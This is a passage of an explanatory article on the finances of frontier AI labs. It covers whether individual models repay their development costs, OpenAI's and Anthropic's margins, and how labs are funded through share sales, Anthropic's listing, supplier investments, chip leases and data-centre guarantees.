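If development costs grow more slowly, the company's loss becomes a profit, while the result for the current model stays the same. Fast growth in these costs is dangerous because the next model needs higher sales to recover them. A $10 billion model with a 75% margin needs $13.3 billion in sales over its life to break even, more than three times its predecessor's sales. Amodei told Collison that sales do keep pace, because customers such as drug companies often judge a model trained with ten times the resources to be worth about ten times as much. That is an impression from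 sales conversations, and a lab that spends $10 billion relying on it can't check it until the model is on sale.

The argument also depends on what counts as a model's cost. Amodei's examples refer to the cost of training a model. If that means only the final training run, it leaves out most of the cost of development. Epoch AI estimated that final runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2024. At that ratio, a model whose final run cost $1 billion might have cost $10 billion to develop, including research and experiments, and the $3 billion left after serving costs would repay less than a third of that.

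### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, is the most detailed outside test of the argument. It covers August 7 to December 11, 2025, when GPT-5 and its update GPT-5.1 were OpenAI's leading models. OpenAI doesn't report revenue for each model, so the study counts everything the company sold in those four months. The figures below are from the March 2026 revision, which raised the estimate of serving costs and lowered the estimate of marketing costs.

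| GPT-5 period | $ billion | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 | Monthly sales rising from just over $1 billion in July to about $1.7 billion in December |
| Serving all users | 4.3 | Reported 33% margin for 2025, applied to the period, plus $0.2 billion of other computing costs |
| Staff | 1.2 | 40% of the pay of about 3,500 employees, mostly in shares |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 | Spending of $0.3 billion in 2024, scaled up with revenue |
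| Legal, offices and administration | 0.2 | 2024 spending, multiplied by 1.6 to 2 |
| Development before release | 5.3 | 35% of an estimated $15 billion for 2025 |

After serving costs, OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue, or a little under $2 billion. The study's likely range is 25% to 45%. Subtracting staff, marketing and administration costs as well gives an operating margin before development of −5%, with a range from −30% to 10%. This margin excludes the roughly 20% of revenue that OpenAI reportedly passes to Microsoft. Including it would put the company clearly at a loss before any development costs.

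The development figure covers April 16 to August 7, from the release of o3, OpenAI's previous leading reasoning model, to that of GPT-5. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on development in that time, far more than the roughly $2 billion it then made after serving costs. Sevilla and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 probably didn't repay its development while it was the leading model. They attribute this to its short time in the lead, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months.

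They also added GPT-5.2, which replaced it in December, to the calculation. This added about $2 billion after serving costs over three months, for a total of about $4 billion, but raised the development cost to more than $7 billion. They suggest that another three months of sales might close the gap, but at February's rate of $700 million a month, it would take more than four months.

Several of these inputs are guesses. The 40% of staff pay charged to running the models simply matches the share of OpenAI's compute used for serving. Counting development costs only from April leaves out earlier work that helped GPT-5, such as the o1 reasoning model, but it also charges GPT-5 for research that will benefit its successors. The study therefore calls its calculation illustrative.

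OpenAI's audited accounts, which leaked after the study appeared, allow a partial check of its estimates. They show research and development spending of $19.18 billion for 2025, compared with the study's $15 billion, and 35% of that higher figure would be $6.7 billion. They also show a higher gross margin, 43%, though that probably leaves out much of the cost of free users. The audited full-year operating margin before research and development was −13%, well within the study's range.

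The serving margin matters more than these corrections. The table shows how long OpenAI would have had to sell the GPT-5 generation, at its average monthly revenue of about $1.46 billion, to recover either figure for the development cost.

| Serving margin | Months to repay $5.3 billion | Months to repay $6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the study) | 12 | 15 |
| 43% (audited gross margin) | 8 | 11 |
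| 60% | 6 | 8 |
| 85% (SemiAnalysis's figure for Anthropic) | 4 | 5 |

With the margin that SemiAnalysis gives Anthropic for 2026, GPT-5 would have nearly paid for itself in the four months it had. The study is strong evidence that Amodei's argument didn't hold for OpenAI in 2025, but much weaker evidence that it fails for a lab with higher margins.

It also shows that counting by model does little to lower the cost charged when models have short lives. Sevilla and colleagues assume that OpenAI's development spending grew by a factor of 2.3 a year, or about a third every four months. Charging GPT-5 with the earlier months' spending instead of the current months' therefore makes the monthly cost only about a quarter lower. In Amodei's example, costs grow tenfold in the year between training and sales, so the cost charged is 90% lower.

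Sevilla and colleagues don't conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, because an unprofitable model can still attract customers and help a lab raise money for the next one. They think AI companies may well become profitable as models get cheaper to run, more businesses sign up and advertising brings in revenue from free users.

### Revenue per dollar of compute at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus includes a measure called compute efficiency, which is revenue per dollar of compute and infrastructure costs. Lorica reports that it rose from about $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The costs include computing for new models as well as for serving users, so a figure above $1 for a year means that the lab's sales that year covered all its compute.

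Sacra puts Anthropic's second-quarter revenue at $11.555 billion. Dividing that by the ratio of 2.08 gives compute spending of $5.56 billion. Tully gives the same total, rounded to $5.6 billion.

Older figures give the same answer. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, Parekh (2026) puts compute costs at $2.51 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. Revenue that quarter was $376 million, so compute cost $0.94 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025, which leaves $1.39 billion for the second quarter. Parekh says compute costs then grew by 300% in a year, which brings them to $5.56 billion.

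Splitting that total between serving and development requires a serving margin. If the 85% figure is right for the quarter, serving cost 15% of revenue, and the rest of the compute spending went to development.

| Serving margin, second quarter of 2026 | Serving, $ billion | Development compute, $ billion | Development share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.73 | 3.82 | 69% |
| 80% | 2.31 | 3.24 | 58% |
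| 70% | 3.47 | 2.09 | 38% |

At 85%, Anthropic spent 33 cents on development compute for each dollar of revenue, down from about 91 cents in 2025 on Epoch AI's estimate. Quarterly spending on development compute rose to almost four times the 2025 average, but revenue rose to ten times its 2025 average.

A lab with a ratio above $1 can still make an operating loss, because it also has to pay its staff, cloud partners and other costs. In the second quarter, these costs took 43 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's revenue, so it needed a ratio of about $1.77 to break even. Its actual ratio was $2.08, so it made an operating profit. In the third quarter, the ratio fell to $1.72 while the break-even ratio rose to about $1.82, so Anthropic made a loss. Without the $2.0 billion donation charge, it would have needed a ratio of only $1.50 to break even.

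Anthropic's models also look profitable when counted by model. At an 85% margin, it had $9.8 billion left after serving costs in the second quarter. That is more than its entire compute bill for the previous nine months, when it developed many of the models it sold that quarter. That bill was about $8.4 billion, including the cost of serving customers. If cloud marketplaces kept a fifth of the sales made through them, the margin would fall to about 75%, but the remaining $8.7 billion would still cover the bill. Research staff would add to the cost, but Anthropic doesn't publish their pay separately.

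So Amodei's argument probably held for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, although GPT-5 had failed the same test a few months earlier. Anthropic's models passed largely because demand grew so quickly after the company had paid to develop them. The models it was developing in the second quarter cost far more, so they will need much larger sales to pass.

Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that once growth settles down, he expects a lab to spend $100 billion a year on compute, half on serving and half on training. The serving half would support $150 billion of revenue, leaving $50 billion of profit after paying for all compute but before other costs. Revenue covers all compute as long as training's share of compute spending is smaller than the serving margin, which is the share of revenue left after serving costs. In Amodei's example, the training share is 50% and the serving margin is 67%. Anthropic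 met the same condition in the second quarter of 2026, with a training share of 69% and a serving margin of 85%.

He added that a lab has to order computing capacity long before it knows what demand will be. If demand falls short, too much of the capacity is left for research and the lab makes a loss. If demand is higher than expected, serving customers uses capacity planned for research and profit rises.

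Anthropic's third quarter didn't follow that pattern. The company rented capacity at high prices to meet the extra demand, and made a loss. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace this capacity with its own cheaper, dedicated infrastructure as that infrastructure comes into use. Until then, a lab that underestimates demand can lose money as well as research time.

### Could a lab stop training and be profitable?

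OpenAI would have made an operating loss of about $1.7 billion in 2025 even with no research and development. Ending the training of new models would therefore not have made it profitable that year, though people who think labs are sound businesses sometimes say that labs could make money this way whenever they liked.

This was true of Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026, at least at first. Without the $3.8 billion of development compute, its operating profit would have been about $4.8 billion instead of just under $1 billion. Each dollar of lost revenue would then have reduced profit by about 85 cents, so profit would have stayed above its actual level until revenue had fallen by 39%. That would take nearly ten months if departing customers cut revenue by 5% a month, or three months at 15%. These figures leave out the growth that Anthropic would have given up, and they hold only if it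 could have stopped paying for the development chips or used them to serve customers.

Amodei doesn't believe a lab could stop training new models for long. He told Dwarkesh Patel that a lab that never trained another would fall behind and lose its demand. Patel guessed that such a lab would profit for two months and then lose its margins. For Anthropic's gain from stopping to disappear that quickly, its revenue would have to fall by about 22% a month.

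More than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models released in the six months before September. Lorica takes this as a sign that the company can't easily slow down. He thinks cutting research might improve margins for a while but would give competitors an opening.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't measure how many customers would have gone to a competitor if Anthropic had released nothing. It shows that customers quickly move to a lab's new models when it releases them, but many of them would presumably have kept using the old ones otherwise.

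Mowshowitz describes the third quarter as a rough patch for Anthropic, when users disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, but its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. When a lab loses ground for a few months, then, its growth may slow before its sales fall. But demand for AI was rising quickly everywhere and Anthropic was still releasing models, so a lab that stopped releasing them would probably do worse.

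One reply to Lorica's concern is that a lab needs to keep training mainly because its rivals do. If they all slowed down together, each model would stay competitive for longer and earn more, and no lab would fall behind the others. Amodei expects something similar eventually, with labs spending about as much on each new model as on the last one, because development costs can't keep growing faster than the economy. He also thinks extra research spending brings smaller and smaller gains, which gives labs a reason to stop raising it.

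Slowing development would help some labs far more than others. Anthropic could have eliminated its third-quarter operating loss by cutting its development compute by 8% to 16%, depending on how much of the short-term compute went to serving models. OpenAI could have halved its research and development spending in 2025 and still lost more than $11 billion.

Each lab would also gain by continuing while the others slowed, so none has much reason to slow down first. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's October prospectus treats most of what it calls pacing the frontier as something the whole industry has to do. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

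Dwarkesh Patel raised a further problem that would remain even if every leading lab agreed. A lab can charge a high price only while its model is better than the alternatives, so if the leading models stopped improving, cheaper ones would catch up and push prices down. Amodei replied that very few companies have the money and skill to build these models, and that the models differ more from one another than cloud services do. He expects three or four labs to keep reasonable margins, as the large cloud companies have. But unlike cloud companies, AI labs compete with free, open models similar to the ones they sold a year earlier. Open models already give some of Anthropic's customers a cheaper choice, and they would have more time to catch up if the leading labs slowed down.

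## Tracing who pays for the shortfall

Larkfield, the invented lab, burns $7 billion of cash a year, which has to come from backers. They can buy its shares, lend to it, or pay for equipment that the lab then rents. To judge how long this can go on, an outsider needs to know what each kind of funding costs the lab and when that funding could stop.

### Selling shares privately

A lab that sells new shares pays no interest and never has to return the money. Its existing shareholders bear the cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. The part sold is the amount raised divided by the valuation, if the valuation includes the new money. The figures for the private rounds below come from inter.capital, an investment firm's research site. The November row covers Anthropic's stock-market listing and a private sale on the same terms. It uses the rounded valuation from *Anthropic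 prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

| Sale | Raised, $ billion | Valuation, $ billion | Part of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2025 | 13.0 | 183 | 7% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 29.2 | 380 | 8% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 122 | 852 | 14% |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 7% |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 117.6 | about 1,500 | 8% |

Anthropic raised nine times as much in November 2026 as in September 2025 but sold about the same share of the company, because its valuation had risen eightfold. OpenAI sold about twice that share in its one round.

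Investors don't have to take part in the next round, so this funding can stop. The price they will pay for shares can also change quickly. *Is there an AI bubble?* (Francis, 2026), a map of deals between AI companies, reported on November 10 that investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic's listing, down from talk of $2 trillion a month earlier. If Anthropic had raised $117.6 billion, its shareholders would have given up about 6% of the company at $2 trillion and more than 9% at $1.25 trillion. Francis also says OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, less than it wanted.

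A lab may not receive all the money from a funding round at once. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's March round. On October 1, it used money from bonds it had sold in September to send $10 billion, which *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes as the last payment. OpenAI was therefore relying on SoftBank's ability to borrow as well as its willingness to invest.

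OpenAI's round also depended on three companies, Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, for 90% of the money. Amazon contributed $50 billion and Nvidia $30 billion. Both sell computing or chips, which gives them a reason to invest that an ordinary shareholder doesn't have.

### Convertible notes

Convertible notes are loans that turn into shares. They let a young company raise money before settling what its shares are worth. Suppose Larkfield borrowed $3 billion this way and now owes the noteholders shares worth $12 billion. Its other shareholders have given up $12 billion of shares in return for $3 billion.

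If Larkfield's valuation had fallen instead, the shares might be worth only $1 billion. The noteholders would then prefer repayment in cash, and Larkfield would have to find $3 billion when investors were least willing to provide it. Notes that cost a lab little cash while it is doing well can therefore become a burden when it isn't.

Amazon bought $8.0 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's latest quarterly report that the notes were converting into non-voting preferred shares. Once a note has converted, its holder can no longer ask Anthropic to repay the loan.

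### What Anthropic's listing raised

Reports of Anthropic's November 2026 listing gave totals from $79.4 billion to $119.5 billion, depending on which shares they counted. On November 18, Anthropic set the price at $83 a share and gave the banks running the sale an option to buy 147 million extra shares (Anthropic, 2026). Two days later, it announced that the banks had used the whole option and that seven business partners had bought shares privately at the same price (Anthropic, 2026).

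| | Shares, million | Value at $83, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| New shares in the original offering | 956.4 | 79.4 |
| New shares under the banks' option | 147.0 | 12.2 |
| Existing holders' shares | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| Whole public offering | 1,127.0 | 93.5 |
| Private sale to partners | 313.3 | 26.0 |
| Public and private sales together | 1,440.3 | 119.5 |
| Anthropic's part, before fees | 1,416.6 | 117.6 |

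The $2.0 billion from existing holders' shares went to those holders, so it can't pay for Anthropic's computing. The lab's funding is $117.6 billion, less the banks' fees.

The figures for the private sale are also consistent. The partners bought 313,253,007 shares at $83 each, which comes to $419 less than $26 billion. They evidently agreed on a dollar amount and divided it by the share price.

Anthropic must have split its shares between May and November, apparently about ten for one. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 1.6 billion shares in May and 18 billion in November, a far larger increase than new share sales explain. Adjusted for the split, the $83 November price was roughly 40% higher than the $589.01 that the lead investors paid in May.

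A listing brings in money once. Anthropic can sell more shares later, but only at that day's market price, and customers, staff and lenders would see if the price was low. In return, it can sell to far more investors than a private lab can.

The seven partners were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC's investment arm. All make chips or memory or sell computing, and they supplied 22% of the new money. They received Class N shares, which carry no votes. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners are the main holders of this class, and the shares generally convert to ordinary voting shares when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer. The partners therefore share in Anthropic's gains but cannot vote on how it chooses its suppliers.

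### Following a dollar through Amazon

Suppose Amazon buys $1 billion of new shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic spends the money at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Providing that much computing costs Amazon $600 million.

Amazon has paid out $1 billion, received it back, and spent $600 million on chips, buildings and electricity. Its accounts show $1 billion of cloud sales and $400 million of profit on them, and it owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares. In effect, Amazon has given Anthropic computing in exchange for shares, which leaves Anthropic's other shareholders owning a little less of the company.

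The actual agreement, from April 2026, is larger and only partly circular. inter.capital reports that Amazon committed $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more as the companies reach milestones, on top of its earlier $8 billion. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion at AWS over ten years. If Amazon pays the full $25 billion and Anthropic spends all of it at AWS, that money will cover at most a quarter of the promised spending, and customers and other backers will have to pay the remaining $75 billion or more.

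The promise averages $10 billion a year, or about 15% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Customers could therefore pay for it at the current level of sales, although AWS is only one of several suppliers.

inter.capital describes the whole $25 billion as equity, but Amazon's own report is more complicated. Cape Fear Advisors found in it a credit facility that Anthropic can use as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing, and an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more. So part of the $20 billion may be loans, and it arrives along with the capacity it helps to pay for. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which is May 2029. The AWS promise runs until about 2036, so for most of its term Anthropic will have to pay without this help.

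Amazon has already made gains on paper from the arrangement. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, and estimates that its stake was worth $135 billion to $160 billion at the May valuation. The gains raise Amazon's reported profit, but Amazon can't spend them unless it sells shares.

### What Nvidia has promised OpenAI

Nvidia's funding of OpenAI has changed form several times, and old figures for it still circulate. Smith's *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (2025), citing Bloomberg, reports that Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which in turn committed to filling its new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. The agreement was a letter of intent. By February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling the $100 billion "never a commitment", according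 to The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026). Nvidia then put $30 billion into OpenAI's March funding round.

In July, reports said that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. The guarantee it signed in August is limited to $105 billion and covers an Ohio campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank group company, is developing. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, described the terms in remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research. OpenAI takes 20-year leases on about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity, which will hold only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. The guarantee takes effect in phases as conditions are met, starting in Nvidia's fiscal 2029, most of which falls in 2028.

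*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that the guarantee covers the value of the data centres, although Lee describes it as a guarantee of OpenAI's rent. Suppose OpenAI abandoned a building with $10 billion of debt on it, and the owner could recover only $6 billion from another tenant or a buyer. A guarantee of this kind would cover the missing $4 billion, but it wouldn't pay OpenAI's monthly rent.

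As of November 2026, Nvidia's support for OpenAI consists of a $30 billion share purchase and a guarantee that has not yet taken effect. OpenAI can spend the $30 billion. The guarantee makes it easier for the landlord to borrow but gives OpenAI no cash.

Lee traces a wider loop of payments. SoftBank borrows to buy OpenAI shares, and OpenAI pays Nvidia for chips and SB Energy for data centres. Nvidia has also announced an investment in SB Energy. But the campus is due to open in stages from 2028, so most of the rent payments are still to come.

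### The case against circular deals

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, have measured how common these arrangements are. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) covers 972 investment relationships among AI companies between 2021 and 2025. It counts a relationship as circular if the investor and the company it funded also traded with each other at any time in those five years. Other AI companies supplied 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies. Circular deals made up 16.1% of the deals between AI companies but 46.4% of their value, so they were much larger on average than other deals.

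The 46.4% figure overstates the suppliers' own contribution because the method counts a whole round if any investor in it is also a supplier. It would count all $122 billion of OpenAI's March round, although Amazon and Nvidia provided $80 billion of it.

Critics' first objection is that such deals can inflate demand. If a chipmaker gives a lab $10 billion and the lab spends it on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion more in sales. Its share price may then rise, making it easier to fund the next customer. Outsiders see the growing sales and may build more factories and data centres to meet demand that the chipmaker partly created. Lee compares this with the telecoms boom that ended around 2000, when equipment makers lent telephone companies money to buy their equipment.

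The deals also mean that if OpenAI's sales fell badly short, Nvidia could lose orders, write down the shares it holds and have to pay under its guarantee, all at about the same time. Lee finds in Nvidia's reports that its stakes in other companies grew from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July. The Next Web puts Nvidia's largest possible loss on guarantees at $108.5 billion. Gains on shares added $7.77 billion to Nvidia's profit for the July quarter. If those shares fell, Nvidia would report losses on them just as its orders were weakening.

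Poor disclosure makes the danger hard to measure. According to Quartz (2026), the BIS's annual report warns that companies often reveal little about the terms and that borrowers may pledge the same asset more than once. Two lenders could each believe they had first claim on the same chips. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reports that the BIS also warned that a collapse in AI investment could disrupt lending as much as the 2008 financial crisis did.

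### The defence, and a test

Suppliers have good reasons to fund customers even when they aren't trying to inflate their own sales. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can observe how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer is growing. An outside lender has to rely on what the customer reports. Amazon, for example, can see how busy Anthropic's AWS chips are. An investment can also secure something scarce for the lab, such as capacity that a rival would otherwise have rented.

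The Next Web reports that Kress answered the criticism of Nvidia by saying that "we're not making loans" and that independent investors assess each deal for themselves. But a guarantor can lose as much as a lender if the borrower fails, and investors assessing a deal that Nvidia guarantees are judging Nvidia's credit as well as the lab's.

A more useful test is how much of a supplier's sales would remain without the money it has put into its customers. Nvidia has put about $50 billion into frontier labs, and its revenue in the July quarter was $96.2 billion, or $385 billion a year at that rate. Even if the labs had spent the whole $50 billion on Nvidia chips in one year, 87% of that revenue would remain. By the same test, at least 75% of Amazon's sales under its agreement with Anthropic would remain.

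The test is too lenient on Nvidia in one respect. Cloud companies buy its chips partly because labs have promised to rent them, and some labs can pay that rent only with their backers' money. So an outsider should also ask whether a lab's revenue from customers could cover its bills from suppliers.

Anthropic passes this further test for the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue exceeded everything it spent on computing. OpenAI failed it in 2025. The leaked accounts show that $10.59 billion of its research and development spending went to Microsoft, as did about 81% of its cost of revenue, or another $6.1 billion. The total, $16.7 billion, exceeded OpenAI's revenue of $13.07 billion. Even if OpenAI had paid Microsoft all of that revenue, it would have needed backers to cover more than a fifth of what it owed. Some of these costs may not have required cash that year, but OpenAI also had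 to pay staff and other suppliers.

Guarantees need separate treatment because a supplier can use them to win sales before spending anything. In the lease described below, $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. If Nvidia's equipment cost the same per gigawatt, filling the Ohio campus would bring Nvidia up to about $147 billion in sales. That may explain why it would risk $105 billion on buildings it doesn't own.

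### How Anthropic leases $34.5 billion of chips

A lab can also let someone else borrow, and pay rent. The clearest example is Anthropic's lease of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, which Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes in detail. It works as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to rent the chips for five years.
2. A company set up for this one purpose, AI XPV Platform, arranges to borrow $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders, with Blackstone and several global banks.
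3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.
4. AI XPV buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.

Anthropic gets to use the equipment without needing $34.5 billion upfront. In return, it must pay rent for five years, even if it no longer needs the chips. If the rent is the same each year and repays all the debt at an average interest rate of about 6%, it comes to roughly $8 billion a year.

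AI XPV exists to keep the lease, the chips and the debt in one place, so lenders know exactly which payments and equipment back their loans. Lenders also have a backstop from Broadcom, which helps design and supply Google's chips and so gains when Anthropic uses more of them.

The debt has three parts, called tranches, with different rates and different places in the queue for repayment.

| Tranche | Amount, $ billion | Interest rate | Repaid | Broadcom's backstop |
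|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6.0 | 1 point above US government bonds | before B | yes |
| A2 | 24.0 | 5.75% | before B | yes |
| B | 4.5 | 8.5% | last | no |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment. The money from a sale goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders. If it doesn't cover what they are owed, Broadcom pays the difference, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The B lenders get only what is left after the A lenders are repaid in full.

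The next table shows who would lose money if Anthropic defaulted with the full $34.5 billion outstanding. This is a worst case, because Anthropic will have repaid some of the debt before the last equipment arrives. The table leaves out unpaid interest.

| Equipment sells for, $ billion | Broadcom pays, $ billion | A lenders lose, $ billion | B lenders lose, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
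| 15 | 15 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 0 | 29 | 1 | 4.5 |

In the middle case, Broadcom loses more than three times as much as all the lenders combined. It would probably lose orders for new chips at the same time, which is another example of the problem with tied failures.

The gap of 2.75 percentage points between A2 and B is roughly what the protection is worth, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper limit on the value of Broadcom's promise, because A2 lenders are also repaid before B lenders.

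Investors lent the $4.5 billion in the B tranche knowing that they could rely only on Anthropic's rent and the resale value of the chips. This is direct evidence that they trust Anthropic's credit if they are paid enough for the risk. But the tranche is only 13% of the total, and the rest mainly shows that they trust Broadcom's credit.

### Google's support for the data centres

The chips need buildings, and lenders have advanced about $15.2 billion for five data centres that Anthropic will use. Epoch AI lists the loans. The last column shows each loan divided by the site's capacity for computing equipment.

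| Site | Capacity, megawatts | Debt, $ billion | Debt per megawatt, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 | 3.200 | 8.5 |
| Barber Lake | 207 | 1.733 | 8.4 |
| Abernathy | 168 | 1.300 | 7.7 |
| River Bend | 245 | 3.250 | 13.3 |
| Meridian Arc | 430 | 5.700 | 13.3 |
| Total | 1,428 | 15.183 | 10.6 |

At each site, a developer sets up a company that borrows the money, builds the data centre and owns it. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished building and supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Fluidstack's rent repays the lenders. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google covers part of the lenders' losses.

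TeraWulf is the developer at Lake Mariner. Fluidstack's first lease there lasts ten years and can be extended twice, by five years each time. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

Google's promise on each lease takes effect only when that lease begins. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf to finish the buildings. They charge 7.75% on the $3.2 billion, well above the 5.75% on the chip debt that Broadcom supports. Epoch AI attributes the rate to possible construction delays and to the limits on Google's support.

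The leases also differ in length. Anthropic has promised to rent the chips for five years, while Fluidstack owes ten years of rent at Lake Mariner. Halfway through those ten years, someone will have to keep the old chips running, pay for new ones or find another tenant. If nobody does, Google could be called on to pay in the 2030s, long after the chip lenders have been repaid.

Epoch AI concludes from these deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier labs. Anthropic announced the building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and nearly $50 billion of debt followed. This is good evidence that large sums are available to a fast-growing lab with willing suppliers, but weaker evidence that they would be available to a lab whose growth has stalled.

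There is also a limit to how much suppliers can guarantee. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want the same arrangement to pay for more than 20 gigawatts by the end of 2028. At up to $34.5 billion a gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same share as before, its guarantees would total about $600 billion. Later deals will probably need either other guarantors or more lenders willing to rely on the labs alone for repayment. Nvidia is also looking for such lenders, with a plan to raise over $500 billion from outside investors through six financial firms.

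### Who bears the loss if a lab can't pay

Companies can take on large risks through guarantees and leases that they don't report as debt. In November 2026, the US Federal Reserve looked at seven technology companies, including Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Broadcom and Nvidia. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that they had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet begun and made more than $2 trillion of other promises, such as guarantees like Nvidia's in Ohio and contracts to pay for capacity whether or not they use it.

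The $3 trillion is the most the companies could owe, spread over many years, so it shouldn't be added to their debt. Not all of it supports frontier labs, since these companies also build for their own use. But commitments like these can let a lab's landlord borrow against a larger company's credit without the loan appearing in that company's debt.

The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of the data-centre debt. Insurance customers and savers who have never bought a lab's shares may therefore be exposed to its failure. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, warned that investors may sell more heavily in a panic because they can't tell where the risk lies. That could leave a lab unable to get new loans after trouble at a different company.

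In a panic, the lab's existing loans and leases stay in place, but it can no longer arrange new ones, and its rent stays the same.

### Subsidy or investment

An AI service is subsidised when customers pay less than it costs to provide and someone else covers the difference without getting anything of equal value in return. People often say that investors subsidise AI, but a backer that receives shares or interest it reasonably expects to be worth the money is investing, even if the investment later fails.

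Most of the money labs have lost went on development, so their backers have mostly been investing. That was true of OpenAI in 2025. Free ChatGPT users certainly received a subsidy that year, but paying customers very probably spent enough to cover it.

If free use instead pushed Larkfield's cost of serving all its users $1 billion a year above its revenue, its backers would be paying for other people to use the model. They could still defend this as an investment if many free users later subscribed. If few did, it would be a subsidy that would end when the backers lost patience.

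Anthropic has so far spent less of its investors' money than its losses suggest. Mowshowitz notes that by its October filing the company had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, puts its cash lower, at $112.4 billion, perhaps because that figure leaves out some investments. On either figure, most of the money was still unspent, so investors have mainly been funding Anthropic's future purchases.

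The price a supplier pays for a lab's shares helps to separate investment from a discount on what it sells to the lab. If a chipmaker pays $10 billion for shares that other investors would value at $7 billion, the extra $3 billion is effectively a discount on its chips. Anthropic's seven partners paid $83 a share in November, the same as the public, so there is no sign of a hidden discount. Amazon, by contrast, appears to have paid too little in April. It bought $5 billion of shares at the February valuation, and a month later other investors paid 2.27 times as much per share, which made the shares Amazon had bought worth about $11.4 billion.

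OpenAI's March round is harder to judge because two suppliers provided about two thirds of the money. SoftBank, the only other very large investor, also has an interest in OpenAI's success as a tenant. The price is therefore weaker evidence of what an investor with nothing to sell would have paid.

A backstop can contain a subsidy even if no money changes hands at first. If Broadcom charges nothing for its promise, it is giving Anthropic cheaper credit, worth at most $660 million a year on the A2 debt, and hoping to earn it back on chip sales. Google's rights to TeraWulf shares are a form of payment, so its support is closer to an ordinary business deal. Both suppliers will offer new guarantees only as long as they expect to gain from them. If one stopped, its existing guarantees would still bind it, but the lab would have to finance its next data centre without that supplier's backing.

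## Reading the accounts of a technology group with a lab inside it

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, mostly with advertising revenue, so the lab doesn't sell shares or negotiate loans itself. Meta funds Meta Superintelligence Labs, and SpaceX funds xAI, the Grok developer it absorbed in February 2026. A lab like this can run an operating loss as long as its parent is able and willing to cover it. Outsiders usually can't tell how large the loss is, or even whether there is one, because the group reports the lab's revenue and costs together with those of other businesses.

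### What the segment rules require

US accounting rules require a listed company to report revenue and profit for each of its segments. The segments have to match the divisions whose results the company's chief decision-maker reviews when deciding where to put money. One of these divisions generally needs its own line once it reaches a tenth of the group's revenue, profit or assets. A company could therefore spend $100 billion a year on AI without having an AI segment, if management plans and reviews the spending through other divisions.

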